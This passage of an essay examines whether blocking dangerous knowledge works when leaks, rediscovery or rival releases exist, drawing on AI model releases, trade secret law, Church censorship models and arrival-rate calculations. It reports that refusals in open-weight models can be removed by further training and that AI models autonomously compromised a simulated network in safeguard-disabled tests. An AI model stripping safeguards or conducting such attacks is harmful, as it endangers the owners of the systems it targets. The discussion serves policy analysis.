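# Blocking dangerous knowledge that can arrive from other sources

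## What it means to block knowledge, and how it arrives anyway

Governments, companies, churches and academic journals have all tried to keep knowledge away from people who might do harm with it. A block is any measure meant to do this, such as a ban on a book, a secrecy stamp on a physics report, or a decision not to release a piece of software. Whoever imposes a block rarely controls every source of the knowledge. An insider may leak it, a stranger may work it out independently, or a competitor may give it away. People have long asked how much a block achieves when such other sources exist, and artificial intelligence has recently added new cases.

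In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. By the company's own account, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave early access to eleven named partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything as capable. The company expected others to catch up, writing in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

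Rivals were close. That April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded, in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that models anyone could download trailed the leaders by four to seven months on AISI's tests, though AISI cautioned that this lag did not predict whether they would repeat the April jump. In October, Anthropic itself widened access, with three tiers for security professionals who qualify. Whether the block counts as a failure depends on what one wanted from it, and on the meaning of some terms that people often confuse when they argue about secrecy.

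### Models and their weights

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A training process adjusts the weights, using huge quantities of text or other data, until the program's output is good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it as they please.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only by sending questions to its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The main difference for blocking is that the developer of a closed model can reverse a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged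 self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer collects the model's answers and trains another model on them.

### Knowing and being able

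*Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* (Müller, 2006) distinguishes information that something is the case from information about how to do something. Dangerous knowledge includes both the facts and the methods that would help someone do serious harm, and a dangerous capability is the ability to act on them. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for any risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard may lie in detailed data such as a blueprint, in an idea alone, or in drawing an adversary's attention to something already published.

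Having the knowledge does not guarantee having the capability. Müller's own example gives part of the reason. A thief who steals a diary has access to its contents, but he acquires the information only by reading it, and he acquires nothing if the script is indecipherable. A reader must also be able to use the information. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discuss an attacker's capacity to absorb and apply research. The attacker must notice the research, understand it, and supply whatever else it requires, which may include money, equipment or considerable further knowledge. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that skilled people have learned it through practice and never written it down, so someone with a correct book on violin-making may still need years to learn to make a violin.

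Shevlane and Dafoe infer from this that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. If that is right, blocking the knowledge also mainly affects this group.

The zone can move. Hagendorff's *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) describes "deskilling", in which manuals and ready-made software steadily lower the expertise that a harmful use requires. AI models may take this much further because they can do the work as well as explain it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave models only the goal of taking control of a well-protected simulated company network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, with GPT-6.2 Astra doing so at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6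 Sol failed every time.

The test still differed from a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, the result suggests that the gap between knowledge and capability is now narrow for software, where the materials cost next to nothing. There is no reason to suppose it has narrowed equally in fields that need a laboratory or a factory.

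### Where to put a block

A laboratory or a state can block knowledge at the earliest stage by deciding not to do the research. Bostrom argues that a country far ahead of its rivals in conventional arms might harm itself by rushing to invent a fission bomb, because military discoveries tend to leak and the country may end up facing rivals who have the bomb too.

The next place to block knowledge is publication, where a researcher can choose how much to share. Hagendorff's scale of availability runs from an idea, through a concept paper, a detailed paper, trained models and source code, to a ready-made product. The less a researcher shares, the more expertise a reader needs. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 but held back the weights of the larger versions and released them in stages.

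A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (1970), whose members included the physicist Edward Teller, thought there was little to gain from classifying basic research. It wanted secrecy for the stages close to design and production, covering detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. This fits the point about tacit knowledge, because the craft of making something work is harder to pass on than the idea behind it, and therefore easier to keep secret.

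With an AI model, knowledge can be blocked at four further places. One is the training data, from which a developer can remove dangerous material so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that one such filter used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run, though it also discarded many harmless documents. They leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful abilities are closely linked, as in computer security. For example, Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so it is hard to see which documents a filter would have had to remove.

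A developer can also block the model's answers, either by training the model to refuse certain requests or by adding separate filters that inspect questions and replies. It can make access depend on who the user is, as Anthropic does when it vets security professionals before giving them a less restricted service. Finally, it can keep the model's weights private.

These places are not equally good, because the blocks on answers and users work only while the weights are also blocked. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without filters or customer checks, and a modest amount of further training can remove its refusals. The gap that data filtering left in the model's knowledge may remain, at least until someone fills it.

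### Leak, rediscovery, release by someone else

Knowledge most commonly leaks when an employee changes jobs. Chief Justice Burger described one such case in the US Supreme Court's judgment in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). In 1949, the Harshaw Chemical company began to grow a type of synthetic crystal that is useful for detecting radiation. Its first was less than two inches across. By 1966, after 17 years of work and more than a million dollars in spending, the company could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Some of its employees then left for a new competitor, Bicron, which started up in August 1969 and had grown a 17-inch crystal by the following April, about eight months later.

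Bicron needed people with the know-how, although nobody had to carry off a crystal furnace. A leak of digital information needs less. As Müller points out, digital copies are identical to the original, unlimited in number, cheap, and hard to trace. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model and needs only the computers to run it. Distillation is a slower and less complete leak, in which the weights stay where they are but part of what the model can do gets out through its answers.

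Independent rediscovery means reaching the same knowledge without taking it from someone who already has it. A baker who has never seen a rival's recipe may produce the same loaf by trial and error, and the rival has no ground for complaint. American trade secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it allows independent invention and reverse engineering, which means working backwards from the finished product to the method. Reverse engineering falls between a leak and a rediscovery, because the holder has supplied the product but not the method. The Supreme Court described patent law as a barrier and said that trade secret law, by comparison, "functions relatively as a sieve".

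The Court went further and held that a secret invention would very probably not stay unique for long, because discoveries come when the time is ripe for them. It relied on sociologists who had collected cases of multiple discovery, but gave no figure for how long the wait might be. Bicron's crystal doesn't show whether the Court was right, because the company used Harshaw's secrets to make it. The Court also observed, and this is harder to dispute, that once an invention is in public use, competitors know the problem has a solution and may try harder to find it. Bostrom similarly says that merely demonstrating that an atomic bomb was possible conveyed valuable information. On this reasoning, Anthropic revealed valuable information in April 2026 by describing what Mythos Preview could do, even though it kept the weights to itself.

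The remaining route is release by someone else who has the knowledge legitimately and sees no reason to hide it. Many apartment buildings and hotels use locks that one master key can open. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in such systems that let the holder of an ordinary key work out the master. A lock manufacturer that had known of the weakness and kept quiet would have gained nothing more from its silence after that day. With AI, the other source is often a rival developer. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a downloadable Chinese model reached 73% of the goals in simulated break-ins in tests by the company Vals, against 81% for an OpenAI model that only approved customers may use.

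A holder of knowledge can reduce leaks by guarding its premises and choosing its staff carefully, but it has hardly any power over the other two routes. The Defense Science Board noted that although the United States and the Soviet Union had each spent heavily to protect their technical secrets, Britain and China developed hydrogen weapons without long delay.

Researchers who favour publication often argue that their paper can do little harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. This argument depends on counterfactual availability, which is how easily people could get the knowledge if this one source withheld it. (The risk that a release adds to what other sources already create is its marginal risk.) Shevlane and Dafoe accept the argument when attackers could make the discovery themselves. They reject it when other scientists would publish the discovery, and think a researcher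 should ask what decision she would want the whole field to adopt. Their reasoning is good if the field can act together, because every member could otherwise justify publishing on the ground that the others will. It is weaker for a developer whose rivals are in another country and do not intend to follow its example.

### What counts as success

Prevention is the most demanding standard, because it requires that nobody gets the knowledge except those the holder has chosen. The Defense Science Board thought this was unachievable for anything large, and wrote that "truly important discoveries" had never stayed secret. The word "never" deserves some caution, since a perfectly kept secret would not appear on anyone's list of failures. The Board's examples were also facts about what can be done, such as that an atomic bomb will work or that hypersonic flight is possible, and facts of this kind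 are the hardest to hide.

A block may instead delay the spread of knowledge. The Board's experienced members guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. The value of a delay depends on how the holder uses it. The makers of a flawed program can often write a repair in weeks and send it to every user over the internet, after which knowledge of the flaw is of little use to a latecomer. Project Glasswing relies on this reasoning, and AISI accordingly describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. The master-key weakness was harder to repair. Its discoverer knew of no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the locks with a system that has no master key, so a year's silence would have helped building owners very little unless they spent it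 changing locks.

Blocking knowledge may also limit how many people or governments obtain it. The knowledge might reach three governments instead of thirty, or governments but not criminals. The Board was unimpressed by this. It wrote that barriers work best against restrained friends and incompetents, and that neither is a serious threat. That was a reasonable view in 1970, when the Soviet Union was the adversary. It is a poor guide wherever one person or a small group could do great damage, because then the number of people who can act matters a great deal, and less able people far outnumber the rest.

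Finally, a block may leave the knowledge within reach but make it harder to get, by requiring more money, skill, time or risk of getting caught. Casper and colleagues set only this goal for the safeguards inside open-weight models. They write that enough further training will undo any of them, so the practical aim is to make harmful alteration sufficiently difficult. Trade secret law does something similar when it works. The trial court in the Bicron case forbade the former employees to use 20 of Harshaw's 40 claimed secrets until the secrets became public or the employees obtained them from a lawful source. Everyone else was still free to work them out for themselves, though that could take seventeen years and a million dollars.

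A block can therefore fail at prevention and still achieve its other aims. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month, but this does not by itself show that restricting Mythos Preview was pointless, because Anthropic had ruled out lasting prevention in its announcement. It does limit how much delay Anthropic can take credit for. A block can also make things worse. An adversary who notices that something is being concealed may conclude that it is valuable and look harder for it. Bostrom recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

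## Economic models in which censorship works completely or in part

Economists have modeled when a censor gains from blocking an idea and what everyone else loses. Two recent models cover the conflict between religious authorities and science. In one, the state stops every idea it chooses to block. In the other, the Church removes fewer than one in five of the offending books, but this still changes the direction of research for two centuries.

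### A state that can stop any idea

*Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2022) describes a country by two numbers. Productivity, *a*, measures how much people can produce with the science and technology they have. Belief, *b*, measures the strength of faith among the religious, who form a majority and control the government. In each generation, a scientific discovery arrives with probability λ, which the government cannot change. A discovery that spreads raises productivity by a proportion γ. A share *p* of discoveries contradict religious doctrine, for example about the origin of mankind, and these also lower belief by a proportion δ if they spread.

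Each generation lives through two periods. In its youth, before anyone knows what scientists will find, the government decides whether to pay for an apparatus of repression. This may be an inquisition, an office that censors schoolbooks, or a subsidised pseudoscience that confuses the question. In the generation's old age, the government taxes again and spends the money either on ordinary public goods such as roads or on religious ones such as temples and priests. Believers get more out of a temple the stronger their faith is. A discovery that weakens faith can therefore hurt them in two ways, since they get less out of each temple and the government builds fewer.

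The censorship apparatus costs more in a society that knows more. Bénabou and colleagues point to the printing press, the telephone and the internet, each of which made ideas harder to contain. Once the government has paid for the apparatus, it can let harmless discoveries through and block only those that threaten belief. The article assumes that this blocking is "fully effective", so a blocked discovery changes neither productivity nor belief, and even the government cannot absorb it.

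Let V(*b*) stand for believers' well-being in old age when belief is *b*, and T(*a*) for the tax rate that pays for the apparatus when productivity is *a*. In a very devout country, the government blocks if

T(*a*) ≤ λ*p* [V(*b*) − (1 + γ) V((1 − δ)*b*)].

The left side is the cost, which the government pays whether or not a dangerous discovery ever comes. On the right, λ*p* is the probability that one does. The bracket compares old age with faith intact and no new technology to old age with weaker faith and productivity higher by γ. If γ is 10%, then however cheap the apparatus is, blocking is worthwhile only if the loss of faith would lower believers' well-being by more than about 9%.

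For illustration, suppose that well-being is 2 with faith intact and 1.7 after erosion, that γ is 10%, and that the chance of a dangerous discovery is one half. If the government lets the discovery spread, believers' well-being is 1.1 × 1.7 = 1.87, which is 0.13 lower than if it blocks the discovery. Given the one-half chance, the expected gain from being able to block is 0.065, so the government will spend up to 6.5% of people's income in youth on the apparatus.

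The Church can also protect belief by revising its doctrine until it no longer conflicts with the new knowledge, as the Church of England did when it declared Newton's physics compatible with the spirit of the Bible. Revision takes effort, so in the model the Church undertakes it only when belief is of middling strength, because weaker belief is not worth the effort and stronger belief can survive some erosion. The government does not block knowledge when it expects the Church to revise its doctrine. Like the software repairs of Project Glasswing, revising doctrine makes the knowledge less harmful and leaves people free to have it.

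In the long run, countries settle into one of three regimes. In the secular regime, which the article likens to Western Europe, the state doesn't block discoveries and churches don't revise doctrine, so productivity grows at an average rate of λγ and belief fades. In the "American" regime, productivity grows just as fast, but belief holds steady because churches adapt their doctrine. In the theocratic regime, the state blocks discoveries that threaten belief and doctrine stays rigid, so productivity grows only at λ(1 − *p*)γ, from the remaining discoveries.

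Bénabou and colleagues use rough figures, not a formal calibration, to illustrate how blocking slows growth. They suppose a 24% chance each year of a discovery that raises productivity by 10%, and that a quarter of discoveries erode belief. Productivity then grows by 2.4% a year in an open country and by 1.8%, three quarters as fast, in one that blocks every discovery that erodes belief. The gap compounds, so the open country is 16% ahead after 25 years and 82% ahead after a century.

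A theocracy may also end on its own. Harmless discoveries keep raising productivity, and with it the cost of repression, until a moderately devout country stops paying. The most devout countries never stop, but this result depends on the technical assumption that the cost levels off below the most the state can raise in taxes. If the cost rose without limit as knowledge grew, every theocracy would eventually have to stop repressing knowledge.

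In a fuller version of the model, which divides people by income as well as religion, the religious rich decide what the state blocks. In the American regime, greater inequality makes them more willing to block, because poor believers who lost their faith would ally with the secular poor and vote for higher taxes on the rich. Blocking can therefore work for the religious rich while the country as a whole grows poorer.

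The article also reports, using surveys from 1980 to 2010, that countries where more people are religious have fewer patents per head. The relationship remains after controlling for income, education and patent protection. It also appears across American states, but it is not statistically significant in countries with a communist past. The article does not claim to prove cause and effect. This evidence also could not show whether blocking is complete, because partial blocking would reduce patents too.

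### Ideas from abroad

Bénabou and colleagues remark in a footnote that the "impious" ideas often originated abroad, and offer this as a reason for treating the arrival rate as given. That is sensible, since a government can hardly control what foreigners discover. But the ideas' foreign origin also counts against the assumption of perfect blocking. An idea known abroad can arrive again next year in another book or with another traveller, whereas in the model a suppressed discovery never comes back.

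One of the article's historical examples is a leaky block of this kind. Aristotle's lost works on nature reached Western Europe in Latin translation in the twelfth century. In 1210 a church synod forbade anyone to read them in Paris, in public or in secret, on pain of excommunication, and in 1277 the bishop added a list of 219 heretical propositions. The Church reversed the 1277 decree in 1325, after Thomas Aquinas had reconciled Aristotle with Christian doctrine. Aquinas was born fifteen years after the first ban, so it evidently did not keep him from reading the books.

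The Ottoman ban on printing comes much closer to the assumption. Sultan Selim I made printing punishable by death in 1515, and the trade did not grow quickly in Muslim lands until the early nineteenth century. But officials can find a printing shop's heavy equipment, employees and products. We can therefore learn little from a printing ban about how well a state could suppress an argument that fits in a letter.

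Foreign sources enter the model of Bénabou and colleagues only through the cost of the censorship apparatus. They argue that blocking ideas was more expensive in Europe because it was divided into many competing states, between which thinkers could move. In the model, a government with many neighbours that let ideas through must pay more or give up, but if it pays, it still blocks the ideas completely.

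The article does not model leaks directly. If a blocked discovery has a chance *q* of spreading anyway, with all its usual effects, the benefit of blocking is multiplied by 1 − *q*, while the cost stays the same. In the numerical example above, a 50% chance of a leak cuts what the government would pay from 6.5% of income to 3.25%.

The result is worse for the censor if the leaked idea erodes faith but the ban still keeps manufacturers from using it openly. Believers then get 2 when the block holds and 1.7 when it leaks, an average of 1.85. They would have had 1.87 without any block, so the government should refuse the censorship apparatus even if it were free. This reasoning implies that a leak can only weaken the case for censorship, but it leaves out any effect of censorship on later discoveries, which in *Forbidden Fruits* arrive at the same rate whatever the state has suppressed before.

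### Italian scholars and the Index

*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) models later work as depending on what earlier censors left available. Blasutto and de la Croix collected the names of nearly 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and sorted them into five periods of 70 years. They counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions and posthumous publications, and checked which scholars had at least one work on the Index, the Catholic Church's list of forbidden books.

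Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. The Inquisition enforced it, and anyone who kept or read a forbidden book risked excommunication and the loss of property. The Church condemned all past and future works by some authors, and only particular works by others. It also condemned books that had circulated freely for years. Several senior clerics had urged Copernicus to publish his theory that the earth moves round the sun. He published it in 1543, and the Church condemned it in 1616.

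Italian scholarship declined over these centuries. The median Italian scholar of 1470–1539 has 93 publications in the catalogues, compared with 27 for 1680–1749. In Great Britain and Ireland, the median rose from 77 to 137 between the same periods, although the earlier figure is based on only 57 people.

The Church censored 11% of the Italian scholars of 1470–1539, including the most successful. The median censored scholar of that period has nearly 1,200 publications, against 93 for scholars in general. By 1680–1749 the censored share had fallen to 5%, and the median censored scholar had about 170 publications, against 27. Blasutto and de la Croix think talented people increasingly chose safe subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, a competent mathematician in Rome, gave up mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it. But they acknowledge that the figures could also reflect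 a change in the Church's policy.

The comparison of censored and uncensored authors may be misleading for other reasons too. A censor is more likely to notice a famous author, so the high quality of the early victims does not necessarily mean that heterodox work (work that broke with Church doctrine) was better in general. Older authors have also had more time to accumulate editions. For these reasons, the analysis was repeated using the length of each scholar's Wikipedia page instead of the number of publications, and censorship still had a large effect.

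### Where the tipping point comes from

In the model, each generation of scholars reads a certain number of orthodox and heterodox books. A scholar keeps the best idea from each kind and may improve on it. The more books of one kind a scholar reads, the better the best of them is likely to be, so a kind with many books produces better work in the next generation.

Each new printer then meets an author with two manuscripts, one orthodox and one heterodox, and specialises in whichever kind the printer expects to yield the more valuable book. If *m* is the share of heterodox books, the ratio of heterodox to orthodox books, *m*/(1 − *m*), is proportional to the quality of heterodox knowledge divided by the quality of orthodox knowledge.

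The Church makes a fraction β of heterodox books unavailable to the next generation. For every orthodox book, scholars can then find (1 − β)*m*/(1 − *m*) heterodox ones. The quality ratio in the next generation is the present ratio multiplied by this number. Since the odds move in proportion to the quality ratio, the share *m*′ in the next generation satisfies

*m*′/(1 − *m*′) = (1 − β) [*m*/(1 − *m*)]².

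The square appears because today's share matters in two ways. It reflects how good heterodox knowledge already is, and it determines how many heterodox books the next generation will come across. Solving for *m*′ gives the law of motion in the article:

*m*′ = (1 − β)*m*² / [(1 − *m*)² + (1 − β)*m*²].

The heterodox share stays constant if the odds equal 1/(1 − β), which corresponds to a share of 1/(2 − β). The share grows towards 100% if it starts above this tipping point and shrinks towards zero if it starts below. The tipping point is one half with no censorship and about 0.55 with β = 0.18, the rate that Blasutto and de la Croix estimate for Italy.

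A censor who removes 18% of heterodox books therefore wins if those books make up 52% of the total at the start, and loses if they make up 56%. The table shows both cases over three further periods, along with the case of no censorship. Its figures illustrate the formula using rounded starting values and are not the article's estimates.

| Heterodox share | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
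|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.18, start at 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| β = 0, start at 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| β = 0.18, start at 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

In the article's own simulation, the heterodox share falls from 52% in 1470–1539 to 29% in 1680–1749, and would have risen to 62% without censorship. These figures differ from the table's because of rounding. A starting share of 51.5%, which also rounds to 52%, produces both final figures. Changing the starting share by half a percentage point changes the final share by about three points.

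Blasutto and de la Croix also let the Church choose when to begin censoring. It must first pay a large fixed cost, much like the government in *Forbidden Fruits*. If heterodox books are very rare or very common, censorship would hardly change their eventual share, so the Church does not pay. This could explain why the Church tolerated some books for generations before banning them, although Blasutto and de la Croix chose the size of the fixed cost so that censorship would begin on the historical date.

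### What a leaky block achieved

At an 18% rate of censorship, readers could still obtain 82% of the heterodox books they would otherwise have found, so censorship would be a poor way to keep existing knowledge from them. It succeeds in the model because it weakens later heterodox research. Scholars find fewer good heterodox ideas to build on and write weaker heterodox manuscripts, printers turn to other subjects, and the next generation finds even fewer heterodox books.

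Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that without censorship the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher in 1680–1749. In their simulation the average log rises from 4.2 to 6.0, which means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar, not 43% more.

They attribute about half of the loss to books that later scholars could not read, and the other half to talent moving into safe subjects. This split is partly a convention, because the two effects overlap and the overlap is divided in proportion to the size of each. One reason they overlap is that orthodox scholarship gained from the additional talent, which offset some of the loss.

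Italy's economic decline also reduced scholarly publishing in the model. If income per head had stayed constant after 1470 instead of falling by about a fifth, the average log of publications would have been 12% higher, roughly a quarter of the effect of censorship. But income affects scholarship in this model only through the number of books that people can buy. Scholarship could also have suffered from poorer patrons, underfunded universities and the shift of trade towards northern Europe, so the model may overstate the damage done by the Church.

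Their test on Great Britain gives the account some support. They lowered the starting level of knowledge by 45% to match Britain's position in 1470–1539, used British incomes, set censorship to zero and kept the other Italian estimates. The simulated publications came fairly close to the real ones in later periods, which they had not used to fit the model. But Britain and Italy differed in many other respects, so the match does not prove that censorship explains the difference between them.

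The baseline model assumes that nobody can get a book the Church has made unavailable. An extension allows for imperfect enforcement, with its strength set to match estimates by the economists Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert of how far the Index reduced printing. Other variants let authors censor themselves out of fear, let the rate of censorship change over time, or use different groups of scholars. In all these versions, the gain from removing censorship is between 27% and 59% on the same logarithmic scale, so the main result holds even if some copies of banned books survived.

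These checks all keep the basic mechanism, in which the current share counts twice. Scholars might instead have sought out heterodox books and read as many as before however few printers offered them, except for the 18% that the Church removed. The odds would then fall by 18% each generation, and a share of 52% would decline to 37% after three. Censorship would still do harm, but there would be no tipping point, and without censorship the share would stay at 52%. I find this version at least as plausible for scholars who knew what they were looking for, since a forbidden book may attract more readers than you would expect from the number of copies.

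The data show the share of scholars the Church censored, but not the share whose work was heterodox (*m*). The model treats the censored share as *m* multiplied by the rate of censorship (β). The baseline keeps β constant, so a fall in the censored share from 11% to 5% implies that heterodox work became rarer. The same fall would have occurred if the Church had grown less strict. The variant with a changing β allows for this, but it still estimates both quantities from the same few figures.

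The starting share also lies very close to the tipping point. According to the estimates, a typical heterodox book was about twice as good as an orthodox one but sold for half as much as an orthodox book of equal quality, which made the two kinds almost equally attractive to printers. If the relative price were 0.52 instead of 0.50, a change of about one standard error, and nothing else changed, the starting share would be above the tipping point and heterodox science would have survived an 18% rate of censorship. The parameters were estimated together, so a different price would probably come with other changes. Still, the finding that such mild censorship was enough depends on the two kinds of book being almost equally attractive to printers. If the heterodox share had been 75%, the Church would have had to remove two thirds of the books.

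### If Italy had not been closed

The mechanism works only on knowledge that needs further research. Knowledge of the weakness in master-key locks was already complete when its discoverer published it, so a burglar with one copy of the paper needed no further research. For knowledge of this kind, a block that lets 82% of copies through has failed. Starvation matters more for a young field, where newcomers must learn from existing work and can easily choose another career.

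It also matters where those newcomers can get their books. Blasutto and de la Croix simulate Italy and Britain separately, with no books passing between them. If foreign editions had replaced some of the books the Church removed, the effective rate of censorship would have been lower. If the heterodox share started at 0.52, imports would have had to replace about 57% of the missing books to stop it from falling. If it started at 0.515, they would have had to replace about 68%. A moderate flow of imports would therefore not have prevented the decline of heterodox science in Italy. But this calculation assumes that imported books were no better than the Italian ones they replaced. As British science improved, each imported book would have given Italian readers more to build on, so fewer would have been enough.

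The Church could not suppress research in countries where it had little power to enforce its Index of banned books. England's Royal Society welcomed Galileo's work, and Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, while the Church still banned Copernicus. The Church allowed Catholics to teach that the earth moves round the sun in 1822, and took Copernicus off the Index in 1846. By then its censorship may have ended Italy's lead in science, but it had not stopped the idea from reaching the people who could keep it alive.

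## Models with several independent sources

Most people who try to block knowledge today cannot block it everywhere, just as the Church could not ban Copernicus everywhere. An AI developer can guard its own model, but other companies are working towards similar ones, and any of them may succeed next month.

### Adding up the arrival rates

The simplest model gives each route an arrival rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the knowledge comes by that route. Suppose that the rates are constant and the routes independent. In a very short time *dt*, knowledge arrives by a route with rate λ with probability λ*dt*. Two arrivals in the same instant are too unlikely to matter, so the chance of an arrival by any route is the sum of the separate chances. The rates therefore add up to a total, Λ. The chance that nothing arrives in that instant is 1 − Λ*dt*, and multiplying this over all the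 instants up to time *T* gives

P(still contained at *T*) = exp(−Λ*T*).

The average wait for the first arrival, or expected delay, is 1/Λ.

In an invented example, the yearly rates are 0.8 for independent rediscovery, 0.3 for a leak and 0.9 for an open release by someone else. A rate of 0.8 gives rediscovery alone a 55% chance of happening within the year, not 80%, because 1 − exp(−0.8) = 0.55. The three rates add up to 2.0, so the expected delay is six months, and the chance that the knowledge is still contained after a year is exp(−2), or 13.5%. The median delay is shorter, about four months, because a few long waits raise the average.

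If the holder stops every leak, the total falls to 1.7, the expected delay rises by one month to about seven months, and the chance of lasting a year rises to 18%. The table shows what happens if other routes close.

| Routes closed | Λ | Expected delay (months) | Still contained after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.0 | 13.5% |
| Leaks | 1.7 | 7.1 | 18% |
| Rediscovery | 1.2 | 10.0 | 30% |
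| Open release | 1.1 | 10.9 | 33% |
| Leaks and open release | 0.8 | 15.0 | 45% |
| Rediscovery and open release | 0.3 | 40.0 | 74% |

Stopping leaks is worth more when fewer other routes are open. It adds one month of delay if rivals are free to release the knowledge and four months if they are not. If leaks are the only route left, stopping them contains the knowledge indefinitely. A holder deciding how much to spend on guards therefore needs to know what its rivals intend to do.

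Even a short delay may be enough. If the makers of flawed software need three months to repair it, the probability that the block lasts that long is exp(−0.5), or 61%. Stopping leaks raises this to 65%.

### What constant, separate rates leave out

In practice, the routes share causes, because a hard discovery is hard for every rival and nobody can release a model that they have not yet built or obtained. Suppose the holder does not know how hard its discovery was, and the total rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 3.6 a year. The average is still 2.0, but the chance that the block lasts a year is now 35%, and the expected delay is nearly 17 months. With one known rate, a block that has survived a year has the same prospects as a new one, whereas here it almost certainly protects a hard discovery and will last another 29 months on average.

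Rivals also speed up when they learn that something is possible. If an announcement doubles the rediscovery rate to 1.6, the expected delay falls from six months to just over four, and stopping every leak raises it only to 4.8. With these numbers, a company that announces its success gets less delay, even if it guards it perfectly, than one that keeps quiet and guards it badly. But keeping the capability secret also has a drawback, since Anthropic could hardly have recruited dozens of organisations to repair their software without telling them why.

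A block may instead slow rediscovery by denying rivals earlier results, as the Index did to later Italian scholars. If it halves the rediscovery rate to 0.4, the expected delay is 7.5 months, which is more than the holder would gain by ending all leaks. This is a reason for a developer to keep its training methods secret as well as its weights.

The model also treats the block as over once the knowledge arrives from any source. But a government that steals a copy will probably keep it to itself, whereas an open release reaches everyone. For a criminal who can neither steal the knowledge nor rediscover it, only the rate of open release matters. With the invented figures, the expected delay for such a person is 13 months, and the chance that the knowledge stays out of their reach for a year is 41%.

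Even an open release may not reach everyone equally. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that banning a dangerous open-weight model would still limit access to it, because most users need a platform such as Hugging Face to download the model or a cloud company to run it, and American law reaches both. He is answering the common objection that a ban is pointless because people around the world copy the model within minutes and only the law-abiding would be stopped. He says a ban would push the model underground, as the law does with stolen credit cards. His argument is convincing for large models, which few people can run on their own machines, but less so for small models or for anyone who can rent computers abroad. MacCarthy himself regards foreign facilities as the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperation with China to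 deal with them.

### Falling costs and the leader's advantage

Arrival rates can also rise over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observe that training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms use it more efficiently. They distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of that level. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, can train a better model for the same money.

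To see how both work, suppose that a model costs $100 million to train today and that the cost halves every year. A developer with $10 million can afford an equally good one in a little over three years. By then, a developer with $1 billion, a hundred times as much, can train a model that would cost $10 billion today. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest investors will usually be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and that governments should use the interval to prepare for when these capabilities are widespread.

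In the arrival-rate model, this means the rediscovery rate grows. If it starts at 0.8 and doubles every year while the other rates stay constant, the chance of containing the knowledge for one year falls only from 13.5% to about 9.5%, but the chance for two years falls from 1.8% to 0.3%. Estimates based on recent experience will therefore be too optimistic about long blocks, even if they are roughly right about short ones.

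The leader's continuing advantage helps only if better models are useful for defence. An attacker with last year's model can do as much damage as before unless someone has used this year's model to fix the weakness the attacker exploits. A bank may be able to do this with its software. This is much less likely where defence requires new vaccines or buildings, which take time to produce however good the model is.

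### Paying every source to keep quiet

So far, closing one route has not affected the others. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006), which models how governments capture the news media, shows why it might. Several outlets have evidence that the government is bad. If even one publishes it, voters find out and remove the government, so silencing most of the outlets achieves nothing. The government can pay outlets to stay quiet, but an outlet that refuses can earn money by attracting readers with the story.

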